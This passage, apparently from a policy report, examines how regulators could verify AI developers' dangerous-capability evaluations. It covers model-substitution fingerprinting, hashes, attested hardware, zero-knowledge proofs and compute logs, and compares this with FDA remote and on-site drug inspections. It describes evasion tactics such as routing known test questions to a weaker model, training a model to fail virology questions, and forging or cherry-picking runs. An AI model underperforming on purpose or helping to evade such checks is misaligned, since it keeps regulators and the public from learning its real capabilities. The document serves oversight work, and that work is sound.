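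All of this takes time and continued access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also recommend stable access, meaning that evaluators can still use a model after the developer has replaced it. Without stable access, a reviewer who becomes suspicious six months later can't rerun the tests on the original model.

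### Why the questions should be new

A developer that knows the test questions can prepare for them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could recognise known questions by matching their text, send only those to the genuine model and answer all others with a cheaper one. A developer that wanted a low danger score could instead send known virology questions to a weaker model, or train the genuine model to fail them.

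A hidden test set, which the developer has never seen, defeats both tricks if they depend on particular questions. The reviewer should first run the known and hidden sets on several unrelated models to check that they are equally hard. If the developer's model then scores 58% on the known questions and 72% on the hidden ones, the gap is unlikely to be chance. However, a filter that diverts every question about viruses would catch the hidden questions too. The developer's servers receive the questions during the test, so each set stays hidden only until its first use.

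### Which model is answering

Cai and colleagues use the term *model substitution* for serving a different model from the one advertised. A regulator needs three models to match: the one the developer evaluated, the one behind the reviewer's interface, and the one the public will use.

Unofficial resellers often substitute a different model for the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 endpoints (the addresses at which a provider serves a model) run by three resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a medical exam through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Some endpoints measured as less harmful than the official model and others as nearly twice as harmful, so a safety test run through a reseller could understate or overstate the official model's harmfulness.

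Resellers substitute models to save money, whereas a developer facing a regulator might do so to hide a dangerous ability. The resellers' substitutions show that the practice is easy, but not how often developers do it. A mismatch can also be accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that server faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

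### Tests of model identity

Asking a model for its name is unreliable. Cai and colleagues could often make models claim another identity by adding one line of instructions. Better methods rely on patterns of behavior that are hard to imitate.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer from the interface is, adjusts for harmless differences in settings, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a model often repeats the same wrong figure and other models give different ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares the distribution of answers to five short prompts with a stored fingerprint of the claimed model.

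Two other methods need more than the text of the answers. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and some interfaces return the probability of each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and track the probabilities of the reply's first token. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use the *seed*, the number that determines a computer's supposedly random choices. If the provider discloses the seed, a checker with a trusted copy of the model can predict almost every token.

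Some of these results use *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen altered case than to a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | What the checker needs | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | 200 answers and the claimed model's weights | False alarms in at most 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest endpoints. When one answer in ten came from another model, it caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings. |
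| Fang and colleagues | Answers from a trusted endpoint | Caught 155 of 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 controls |
| *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* | 250 answers and a stored fingerprint | Separated all 240 substitutions among 16 models from honest service |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Token probabilities | AUROC of 0.915 for small changes to models of up to 8 billion parameters |
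| Karvonen and colleagues | The seed and a trusted copy of the model | AUROC above 0.999 for a compressed version of the model, after 300 tokens |

The perfect scores come from small samples. Fang and colleagues also had no false alarms in 30 further controls under altered settings, but even 46 independent trials without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of about 6%. Detection also depends on which model is substituted. Mei and colleagues almost always detected a model from another company, but when the substitute was one deployment of the same model's previous release and the answers were long, they detected it in at most 7% of cases.

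Closely related models are generally hard to tell apart. Cai and colleagues found that text classifiers that could tell different models apart about 98% of the time did no better than guessing when comparing models with their quantised versions, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. A paying customer might care about quantisation more than a regulator would, since a quantised model usually keeps most of its abilities. A small amount of extra training that teaches the model to fail at virology is a more serious risk for a regulator. LoRA, a form of extra training that uses few computing resources and adds a small set of weights to the model, was hard to detect with any of the methods that Chauvin and colleagues compared in 2025.

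All five methods also require a trustworthy reference. A reseller's customers can compare its model with the official service, but a regulator needs to check the official service itself, and the developer is unlikely to hand over the weights for comparison. Token probabilities are scarce too. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned them. According to Cai and colleagues, several providers restricted related features after researchers used them to reconstruct hidden information about models.

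The regulator can still record a model's fingerprint during the official test and compare it with the public product's fingerprint after release, using an ordinary customer account that the developer can't recognise. A developer that gave the regulator a weaker model would then have to give the same model to its customers or risk detection. This check fails when the two models differ for good reasons. Mei and colleagues audited an endpoint that openly added its own instructions, and their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. If the developer properly tested a version without refusals and released one with them, a fingerprint will show that the two versions differ but not that one came from the other.

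### Detecting swapped responses

A dishonest developer might use the right model but answer one query with the model's response to another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor could notice this.

Researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers, each of which took five numbers and returned yes or no. For every query, they prepared an honest response and a swapped one. The swapped response came from the most similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence, so it looked plausible. They trained a detector on about 1,050 of the classifiers and tested it on about 240 others. They varied the number of queries, the size of the detector and how much access it had to each classifier's internal workings.

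With only the yes-or-no answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the detector. Access to the classifier's raw score, the number behind its answer, raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Access to the last hidden layer (a set of intermediate values inside the network) added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. Even with full access, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, so the typical detector still made many mistakes. When detectors had more than the yes-or-no answers, additional queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

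Small classifiers may not be a good model of frontier AI. A yes-or-no answer reveals almost nothing about the question, whereas a language model writes paragraphs that usually refer to the question, so a reader would often notice a swapped answer. In other ways the experiment was easier than a real audit. Goyal and colleagues could train their detector on a thousand similar networks with known honest and dishonest responses, but no regulator has a thousand frontier models to train on. They also assumed that the internal values shown to the auditor belonged to the swapped response. A developer might forge those values too, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer.

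The same paper's experiments with larger models are a reason not to generalise. On language models with up to 72 billion parameters, detectors trained to recognise lies reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies when they had full access and the most data, but this fell to 0.67 on new kinds of lies. A regulator that asks for internal access should therefore test the detector on the kind of deception it expects to find.

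Internal access also creates risks for the developer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list model theft, manipulation and data leaks among the dangers of remote evaluation.

### Registered runs and published hashes

Replication tests the model as it is now. To protect the evidence of earlier runs, a developer can create records that it can't secretly change later. The simplest method is to register each run by sending the regulator the written plan described in the rule for AI runs before the first scored run starts. The regulator's copy proves that the plan existed by that date, and the developer would need to explain any registered run that has no log. Registration takes a few minutes of staff time and works for a model of any size. But the developer can still run the test privately under many settings first and register only the most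 convenient one.

The regulator can make repeated runs less useful to the developer by choosing the seed after the developer has registered the run. A second run with the same model, settings and seed should give nearly the same answers. The hardware still causes some variation, as it did in the coding tests at zero temperature. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different texts. Special software can remove this variation if the hardware stays the same.

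Once a run has finished, the developer can publish a *hash* of its log, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. If the developer later submits the log, the regulator recalculates the hash and compares the two. A match proves that the file existed when the developer published the hash and has not changed since, but the log may have been false from the beginning. The developer should add a long random number to a short file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file holds only a score out of 200, anyone could find the score by hashing all 201 possibilities.

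A developer can combine the hashes of the 200 transcripts into one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. The regulator can later ask for any transcript and check it against that final hash using only eight other hashes, without seeing the other transcripts. If each new entry in the register also contains the hash of the previous entry, the developer cannot remove an old entry without causing a mismatch in the next one.

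Hashing takes very little computation and can be used on models of any size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies it to the intermediate values inside a model as it produces an answer. The program committed to all the values in 5.8 milliseconds, and a checker then examined a sample. Sampling gives less certainty than proving every step, but the developer doesn't know in advance which values the checker will choose.

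### Running the test in attested hardware

A hash can show whether a log has been changed since it was hashed, but not which model produced it. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues addressed this by running evaluations in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory and is meant to keep out even the machine's owner.

1. The sealed environment starts from published software, and the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded. This is called attestation.
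2. The developer and the reviewer check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the reviewer sends the encrypted test.
3. The environment decrypts both, runs the test and calculates a score.
4. The hardware signs a second statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
5. After release, the same kind of hardware can serve the model and prove to users that its hash matches.

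Running the test in a closed environment proves that a particular model received a particular score on a particular test, without showing the reviewer the weights. The reviewer can also reuse the questions, because the developer never sees them. The environment releases only a total score, so nobody can read the transcripts to find out why the model failed. But the reviewer could write the test program to report separate counts of refusals, tool errors and cut-off answers.

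The largest model that Schnabl and colleagues tested was a quantised version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They report a cost 21.7 times that of an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), but that figure is for a standard processor without the sealed environment. In their table, the sealed version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The quantised model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. A regulator would need to allow for that difference in scores on a dangerous-capability test.

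Newer GPUs can do the sealed work themselves with far less overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that this mode cut the number of requests the hardware could handle by 11.5% to 20.2%. The largest model in that study had 30 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers seven production models on a machine with eight Blackwell GPUs, but it doesn't measure the overhead of attestation or of linking several machines, which the largest models may need. Neither study shows that the seal would withstand an attack.

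Everyone must therefore trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to break into such environments. The developer may also own the machine and have unlimited time alone with it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers. Forging the result would then require breaking into every machine, but breaking into any one of them would be enough to steal the model or the questions.

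### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, to the model's weights. For each question, it then produces a proof that the committed weights lead to the reported answer. The reviewer can check the proof without learning the weights. To prove a score, the developer must also prove that it marked the answers correctly.

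The proof must cover the random choice of tokens as well as the model's calculations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text itself, feed it through the genuine model and record matching internal values. Those values would show that the model had processed the text, but not that the model had generated the text.

Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. *Sable* (2026) puts the speed of one system, zkLLM, at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, which implies about 13 minutes to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate of 18 days for the same answer, but that estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, and one proof can cover a finished answer.

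Sable is 40 to 64 times faster, partly because it ran on a better GPU. At its reported speed, proving a 2,000-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model would take 30 to 50 seconds. Sable does not yet hide the weights. A rival system, FlashProve, hides them and has handled a much larger model at 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter the model uses. If a frontier model used 100 billion parameters for each token and wrote 1,000 tokens for each of the 200 virus questions, one GPU running at FlashProve's speed would need about three hours to prove all the answers, which a regulator could afford for its most important tests.

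Proving the model's calculations would take much longer for tests of AI agents. If the model wrote a million tokens on each of 200 tasks, the same calculation gives a proving time of 130 days on one GPU, or a little over a day on a hundred. The real time would be longer, because FlashProve's result is for texts of about 1,000 tokens and longer texts need more computation per token. A proof of the model's calculations also doesn't show that the websites and tools the agent used were genuine.

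Proving time varies greatly between systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on an ordinary processor. Developers can save time by proving only some layers, which the checker chooses after the developer has committed to all of them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this for a model with 70 billion parameters, but only in a single run. If a developer falsified one layer out of 80 and the checker examined ten, the checker would catch a single false answer 12.5% of the time. Over 50 false answers, it would almost certainly catch at least one.

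Proofs could also help detect model substitution after release. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs for commercial services that tie each answer to weights the company committed to in advance. If the regulator had tested a model with the same commitment, customers could confirm that they were using the tested model. As with attestation, the developer would have to give the regulator and the public exactly the same weights.

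### Runs outside the record

These methods authenticate the runs the developer submits, but none can show that the developer ran no others. A developer could still choose the most favorable settings in private, then register them, hash the log and prove every answer. Stronger proofs could even lead people to trust the selected result more than they should.

To close this gap, regulators could require developers to log all their computing, so that a missing evaluation would leave a hole in the record. In the simplest version, the software that assigns jobs to machines would record which model each job loaded, when it started and ended, and how many chips it used. The developer's administrators could edit this log, so the developer would have to send its hash to the regulator about every hour.

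A stronger version would put the log in the chips. Each chip would sign an entry for every job and number the entries in sequence. If the developer submitted entries 4,117 and 4,119, the regulator would know that 4,118 was missing. The log would resemble the audit trail at Able Laboratories, which analysts could not switch off. The chips would need the right security features, and developers would have to use them for every job.

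The log must identify individual jobs, because evaluations are too small to detect from total computing time. The virus test would take well under an hour on one modern chip, while a company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available a day. Before a release, the regulator could ask for a list of every job that loaded the new model and compare it with the declared evaluations. Many of the listed jobs would be unrelated to safety tests, because staff also use unreleased models for programming and research.

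A developer could disguise an evaluation as ordinary use by sending the questions through the same service as its staff or customers. If 200 test questions were mixed with ten million other requests, a random sample of 10,000 would have about an 18% chance of including at least one. Searching the whole log for the questions would work better, but would expose private conversations. If the developer stored a hash of each request instead, the regulator could search for exact matches without reading anything else, but adding a single space to each question would defeat that search.

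A log covers only the chips the regulator knows about. A developer could run the test on machines rented through another company or in another country. The regulator would need a reliable list of the developer's chips, and an inspector can help check it by comparing the computing records with the machines during a visit.

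## Remote assessments compared with visits in drug regulation

The COVID-19 pandemic offers the closest available evidence on how much a visit adds to remote review, because drug regulators had to work without most visits for months. In March 2020 the FDA postponed routine inspections at home and abroad and kept only those it considered critical. It resumed some domestic inspections that July and began resuming routine foreign ones in January 2021. *Drug CGMP During COVID-19* (Oyster, Williams and Ryan, 2022) reports 155 drug inspections from March 2020 to March 2021, compared with more than 1,650 in each of fiscal years 2018 and 2019. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised concerns about the gap in January 2021, and a congressional hearing followed.

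Instead of visiting, the FDA demanded records, tested product samples and held *remote interactive evaluations*, in which a company shows its plant or its computer screens over video. Regulators in other countries used similar methods.

### The FDA's present rules

The FDA kept these tools after the pandemic. It now uses the term *remote regulatory assessments* for examinations of a company or its records that it conducts entirely from a distance. Under its final guidance, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (June 2025), a drug maker can refuse some requests but not others.

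| What the FDA asks for | Can a drug maker refuse? | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Records or other information, under section 704(a)(4) of the federal drug law | No | Refusal can break the law, and the FDA can block imports |
| A video tour, live interview or shared screen | Yes, before or during the session | No penalty for the refusal alone, but the FDA may inspect, and a pending application may take longer |
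| An on-site inspection | No | The law treats the plant's drugs as adulterated |

A records request can cover anything an inspector could examine on site, including test results, summaries of failed batches and read-only access to electronic databases. The FDA may give the company 15 calendar days to respond. Its September 2025 guidance on pending applications gives 15 business days, or about three weeks, as an example. Companies need this time to find the records, but a dishonest company can use it to fabricate them.

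The FDA does not call remote assessments inspections, so it does not issue a Form 483 at the end of one. It may give the company a written list of problems instead. If a visit follows, the inspectors confirm each remote observation on site before they put it on the form. The FDA can still send a warning letter or block imports based on records alone.

The FDA's September guidance, *Alternative Tools* (2025), covers factories named in applications for new drugs or for changes to approved ones. The FDA may replace a visit if it or a trusted foreign regulator has inspected the factory before and the proposed work is similar to what those inspectors saw. It may also do so if remote tools can resolve the particular risk, patients urgently need the drug, or inspectors cannot travel. The guidance does not apply to routine surveillance or for-cause inspections.

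Companies cannot apply for a remote assessment in place of a visit. Richardson (2025) writes in *RRA, RIE and MRA* that factories with no inspection history, or with unresolved problems from an earlier inspection, should still expect a visit. The guidance is less definite and lets the FDA decide case by case. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes guidance on alternative inspection tools* that the trade group PhRMA had asked the FDA to publish a manual explaining how it decides when an inspection is necessary.

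The FDA can also rely on another regulator's visit. Richardson reports that the agency recognised 206 routine inspections by European, Swiss and British regulators in fiscal 2024, but that neither in that year nor the year before did it recognise any for-cause inspections, which are prompted by a specific suspicion.

### What the remote tools caught

Oyster and colleagues sorted the FDA's warning letters about drug manufacturing by the action that first led to each one.

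| Period | On-site inspection | Records request | Sample testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2020 | 71 | 0 | 14 |
| 2021 | 31 | 11 | 45 |
| January–February 2022 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 107 | 12 | 59 |

All 71 letters from inspections in 2020 concerned visits made before the pause. Video evaluations produced no warning letters in the whole period.

Sample testing was the most productive remote tool, and it did not depend on the manufacturer's statements. Of the 59 letters, 57 went to foreign makers of hand sanitizer. In nearly 70% of the 59, the FDA reported that the product contained an undeclared or dangerous ingredient in place of the declared one. However, testing a bottle shows what is in it but not whether the manufacturer deleted an earlier test, and querying an AI model has the same limitation. The FDA also has the capacity to sample only a small fraction of imports.

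Records requests still regularly lead to FDA warning letters. *Data integrity is ‘biggest issue’ for drug, API firms during inspections* (Craven, 2024) reports that the FDA's drug center had issued 60 manufacturing warning letters in 2024 by May. Mandatory records requests led to 20% of them (12 letters), routine and first-time inspections to 75%, and sample testing to 5%. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) counts 22 letters from records requests in fiscal 2025, or 7% of the 303 letters about drugs and biological products. The fall from 20% to 7% is misleading because the 303 include 143 letters about websites, labels and advertising. Counting only the 22 letters from records requests and the 119 that followed inspections outside clinical research, records requests account for about 16%.

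Thirteen of the 22 letters went to companies in China and only one to a company under US jurisdiction. In all but two cases, the FDA also placed the company on an import alert, which allows it to stop the company's products at the border even if it cannot easily visit the factory.

None of these figures gives a success rate. Twelve letters would be a much better result from 50 requests than from 5,000, but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the FDA does not publish how many remote assessments it conducts or which problems it finds most often.

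The first 12 letters based on reviews of records most often cited inadequate testing of finished products, raw materials and shelf life. They seldom cited flaws in the design and construction of buildings, which are among the most common citations after visits.

The pandemic's first warning letter based on remote records, sent in January 2021, was typical. It went to a maker of skin-care products in Ningbo, China, according to Citeline's *Chinese Firm Hit With Pandemic's First Remote-Records-Based FDA Drug GMP Warning Letter*. FDA (2021) told the company that the documents it had supplied indicated that it did not test the identity and strength of its active ingredients. A dishonest company in the same position could have sent invented test results.

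Other companies never provided the records the FDA requested. Gulf States International acknowledged an email from the agency in October 2022 but did not send them, according to RAPS. The FDA wrote that it therefore had no indication of the level of quality assurance for the company's drugs. It sent similar letters to two other companies in 2023, according to *Three FDA Warning Letters due to Unanswered Requests for Records*. Because refusal is an offence, the FDA did not have to prove anything about the drugs before it acted.

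Remote record reviews were sometimes slow. *FDA sends Warning Letter to Australian OTC Drug Products Manufacturer* reports that the FDA requested records from one company, Natural Beauty Care, in April 2020, put its products on import alert in March 2021 and sent a warning letter in June 2021, almost 14 months after the request.

The figures are less informative about falsified data. About 17% of the 107 letters from inspections, or roughly 18, cited failures to ensure the accuracy and integrity of data. Oyster and colleagues expect remote reviewers to find fewer such problems, because finding them often means examining audit trails and other electronic records on site. That is plausible, but the 12 letters from records requests are too few to test it, since at the same rate only about two would cite such failures. Under its 2025 guidance, the FDA may also request read-only access to electronic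 databases, so a reviewer could examine some audit trails remotely. According to Craven, however, an FDA compliance officer in 2024 called data integrity "the biggest issue" that investigators identify in the field.

### False answers to records requests

The main question for an AI regulator is whether a records request can expose a company that lies in its reply. There are few public cases, and none clearly shows that the FDA proved forgery from the submitted records alone.

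The closest case involves BBC Group, a Chinese company that makes hand sanitizer and other products. According to Oyster and colleagues, it answered a request with inconsistent records. The FDA put the company on an import alert and sent inspectors, who arrived in March 2021 (FDA, *BBC Group Limited*, 2021). *FDA Warning Letter on Significant Data Integrity Issues at Chinese Manufacturer* reports that an inspector who tried to evaluate data from a gas chromatograph was told that all test data from 2018 to 2020 had been irrevocably lost. Inconsistent records can result from forgery or from poor record-keeping, and the loss of the original data makes it hard to tell which. The remote review found the inconsistency, but it took a visit to learn that nobody could resolve it from the instrument's data.

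The private firm The FDA Group describes a later case in which the FDA asked a manufacturer for records in October 2024 and again in November. The manufacturer's vice president of quality replied that the company did not supply the product in question. The FDA had evidence to the contrary, including a contract manufacturing agreement, and the manufacturer did not answer a third request. The FDA blocked the manufacturer's imports in February 2025 and issued a warning letter the next day. The reviewers could challenge the denial without a visit because they did not have to rely on the manufacturer's own files.

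Companies also forge documents for inspectors who visit. In 2019, managers at another Chinese company, NingBo Huize Commodity, admitted that they had falsified cleaning reports, batch records and annual reviews "for the purpose of this inspection" (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Warns Chinese OTC Drug Manufacturer for Falsifying Documents*). The same documents might have passed a remote review, whereas an inspector on site can question the people who prepared a document while examining it.

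The lack of proven forgeries among the records companies send on request is poor evidence that they answer honestly, because a forgery that a reviewer accepts never becomes a public case.

### What inspectors could not do from a distance

A working group of the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA) reviewed its members' experience of remote inspections. The group included the FDA, its British, European and Japanese counterparts and the World Health Organization. ICMRA's *Reflections on the regulatory experience of remote approaches to GCP and GMP* (2021) covers inspections of clinical trials and factories. It explains in detail what inspectors thought they were missing when they worked remotely, but it does not count findings or compare their severity.

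Inspectors' main difficulty with remote interviews was that employees had more time to prepare their answers. Inspectors could not tell how well employees knew their procedures, and someone off camera might be listening or censoring the replies. When a person or document took a long time to appear, inspectors became less sure of where the information had come from and whether anyone had tampered with it. ICMRA also thought that inspectors were better at noticing evasive or nervous behaviour on site, but it gave no evidence that they interpret such behaviour correctly.

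The camera on a video tour also showed only a small part of the room, and inspectors had to explain every movement to the person holding it. Wireless signals often failed in rooms full of chromatography instruments and in walk-in metal chambers such as refrigerators and stability rooms. Ranbaxy's undeclared samples were in refrigerators, so even an honest employee might have struggled to show them on video. Inspectors missed sounds and smells that can reveal a fault in a factory.

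Documents were much easier to review remotely. ICMRA found that inspectors generally saw the same content as they would have on site, unless the records were on paper or privacy rules prevented access. Some regulators bought the chromatography software that laboratories use, so that their staff could examine raw data before a visit and spend their time on site on other things. ICMRA noted that few members had tried this, and that clinical inspectors did not always think they could fully verify data remotely. Remote inspections took about as many hours of work as visits, but regulators spread them over more days.

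Some sites suited remote inspection better than others. ICMRA rated sterile manufacturing as highly complex to observe, and the offices of importers that contract out all their physical work as very simple. An AI developer's evaluation team is closer to the importer's office, because its main evidence is on computers. A narrow camera view would matter little there, but coached answers and unexplained delays would matter as much as in a factory.

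### Studies with numbers

The largest comparison is a survey of 25 international drug companies and eight local ones by EFPIA, the European industry's trade association, presented in Pharmaceutical Technology's *GMP/GDP Inspections* (2021). The companies reported 1,106 inspections in 2020, down from 1,733 in 2019. Fewer than a quarter of the foreign inspections included an on-site visit, compared with more than 80% in earlier years. Yet more than 90% of the companies said the number and type of findings had not changed, and the survey reported no change in their severity.

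The companies should have seen fewer findings in 2020 if remote reviews missed many problems that visits exposed. But the survey asked them for a general impression and did not match remote findings with on-site ones. EFPIA also used the results to argue for fewer visits. Its members are mostly large companies with good records, and none of the foreign inspections in 2020 interrupted a product's supply or the approval of a new one. Weak and strong methods will give similar results when there are few serious problems to find.

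In 2020, the staff who check trial data for drug companies at Beijing Cancer Hospital switched to a remote system. *Minimizing the Impact of the COVID-19 Epidemic on Oncology Clinical Trials* compared their findings on 1,318 participants with those from on-site checks of 1,120 participants in the same period of 2019. Remote checkers recorded significantly fewer problems with original records, consent forms, adverse events and trial drugs. The rates were similar for case report forms, the standard forms a hospital uses to report each participant's data to the company.

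Remote checking would produce this pattern if it made problems harder to find in original records than in the forms prepared from them. However, the trials themselves may have been run differently in the two years. The checkers also worked for the drug companies or their contractors, so the study provides little evidence about how well a regulator could detect fraud by a company.

*A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* covers 2,836 inspections, of which 81.2% led to no action and 18.5% to voluntary correction. These proportions were similar before and during the pandemic. But the FDA does not count remote assessments as inspections, so the comparison is between visits at different times, not between visits and remote assessments. During the pandemic, officials also downgraded more findings to "no action", perhaps because the pandemic had made some departures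 from trial plans unavoidable. Researchers who counted only final classifications could mistake this leniency for better conduct.

Two agencies can record very different numbers of findings even when both visit the same place. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* examined 49 inspections that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency had in common between 2009 and 2015. At 26 trial sites, the FDA recorded 170 findings and the European agency 320. At 23 companies that sponsored or ran trials, the FDA recorded 165 and the European agency 300. An almost twofold gap between one agency's remote reviews and another's visits would therefore be weak evidence that reviewing remotely made the difference.

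### Which companies received a visit

When choosing between a remote review and a visit, ICMRA's members considered a company's compliance history, the date and results of its last inspection, and whether it had previously given inspectors misleading information. In its September guidance, the FDA likewise favours remote tools for factories that have an inspection history. Companies with good records were therefore more likely to receive a remote review, so remote reviews would produce fewer findings than visits even if the two methods worked equally well.

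Suppose a visit detects 80% of serious problems with records and a remote review detects 40%. If 30% of the visited companies have such a problem, inspectors will find one at 24% of them. If 10% of the remotely reviewed companies have one, reviewers will find one at 4%. Comparing these two rates makes visits look six times as effective as remote reviews, although they are only twice as effective.

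The bias can also work in the opposite direction and hide the benefit of visits. The FDA's records requests often led to letters to little-known makers of non-prescription products, among whom problems may be more common. If 60% of those companies had a serious problem, remote reviewers would find one at 24% of them, the same rate as in the visits. A reader who saw only the equal rates might conclude that visits add nothing.

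A better study would review a random sample of companies remotely and then send a separate team, unaware of the results, to the same companies. Suppose the remote reviewers find 12 problems and the visiting team finds 30, including 9 of the same ones. The remote review caught 9 of the visiting team's 30 problems, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all problems, there were about 40 in total, and both teams missed about 7 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss a well-hidden problem.

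Regulators already have some of the data for such a study, since they often review records before a visit. But inspectors normally know what the remote review found, so the two results are not independent. An AI regulator could avoid this by keeping the teams separate for its first few dozen reviews.

### Surprise and presence

In an unannounced visit, unlike a remote review, the inspector is present and the company has had no warning. The FDA's main practices differ in both respects.

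| | Company warned in advance | Company not warned |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector on site** | Most foreign inspections before 2025 | Most domestic inspections |
| **Reviewer at a distance** | Records requests and video evaluations | No regular FDA practice |

Ropes & Gray explains that the FDA used to give foreign factories advance notice of inspections for practical reasons, and that it has to announce remote assessments. In May 2025 the agency said it would conduct more unannounced foreign inspections. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, argued that foreign companies had benefited from a "double standard".

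A researcher would have to compare announced visits with remote reviews of similar companies to measure the effect of an inspector's presence, and announced visits with unannounced ones to measure the effect of surprise. Comparing the FDA's foreign and domestic inspections does not isolate the effect of surprise, because the factories differ in much more than the notice they received. The 2025 change could allow a fairer comparison among foreign factories, provided the FDA does not save its surprise visits for companies it already suspects.

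In the EFPIA survey, no follow-up action was necessary after about 87% of scheduled inspections and 95% of unannounced ones, and Pharmaceutical Technology reports that these proportions have been consistent since 2015. This is weak evidence that surprise makes no difference or reduces findings. Unannounced visits made up only about 8% of the total, or fewer than 90 in 2020, so the 95% figure would leave four or five cases with follow-up that year. Most unannounced visits were domestic, but location alone does not explain the result, since domestic inspections led to follow-up more often than foreign ones in 2020. The two kinds of visit may also have differed in purpose or length, and the published figures do not adjust for either. Unannounced visits are meant to find records before somebody removes them, and follow-up action is a crude measure of whether they do.

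The value of a surprise inspection should depend on what the company could change with notice. A few weeks' warning would not have helped Able Laboratories, because its software kept every failed test. Ranbaxy, however, could have removed the samples from its refrigerators in an afternoon. If the FDA followed its usual practice and warned the company before the 2006 inspection, Ranbaxy left them there anyway. Companies do not always recognise what will incriminate them, which is one reason announced visits still find fraud.

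Inspectors on site can also surprise a company in small ways, even during an announced visit. They can open a door, ask for a file that nobody has prepared, and ask the next question before staff have time to confer. The FDA can do some of this for electronic records over a live video call, but it cannot compel a drug maker to take part. A company that does not want to open a particular folder can end the call. The FDA may then send inspectors, but the company will already know which folder they want to see.

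## Inspecting evaluation records at the developer's premises

An inspector who suspects that a developer has left out a run can look for it in five steps: preserve the logs, collect records that the evaluation team did not write, match those records to the declared runs, question staff separately, and rerun a sample. There appears to be no public account of a government inspector taking all five steps at an AI company. The steps are based on how drug inspectors caught Able, Ranbaxy and Cetero. The outside reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of which steps a developer will allow.

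### Preserving the logs

Deleting files is the easiest way to defeat an inspection, and it can happen unintentionally. Companies often set their storage to erase old files automatically, so a log that existed when the regulator announced a visit may be gone when the inspectors arrive. The regulator should tell the developer to turn off automatic deletion and withdraw the evaluation team's permission to delete files. It should do this in the message announcing the visit, or on arrival if the visit is a surprise. The inspectors then copy the logs and record a hash of each copy.

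Inspectors should preserve more records than they plan to read. If they request only the logs of the virus test, the developer learns which test they doubt. Requesting every evaluation log from the past six months takes little more effort and reveals much less about their suspicions. Inspectors should also save the list of people who could delete files and the history of the deletion settings. That history would show, for example, whether somebody shortened the storage period from a year to a week just after an alarming score, a change the inspectors would want explained.

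These measures do not recover records that the developer deleted before the notice arrived. Only tamper-evident logs that the developer set up before testing would protect records from that period.

### Records from outside the evaluation team

Running a test also creates records that an AI developer keeps for other purposes, much as Cetero kept its door-card data.

| Record | What it can reveal | Weakness |
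|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines | Which model each job loaded, who started it, and when it began and ended | Administrators can edit it, and job names may mean nothing to an outsider |
| Computing bills and meters | How much computing the developer used each day | One evaluation is too small to notice in the total |
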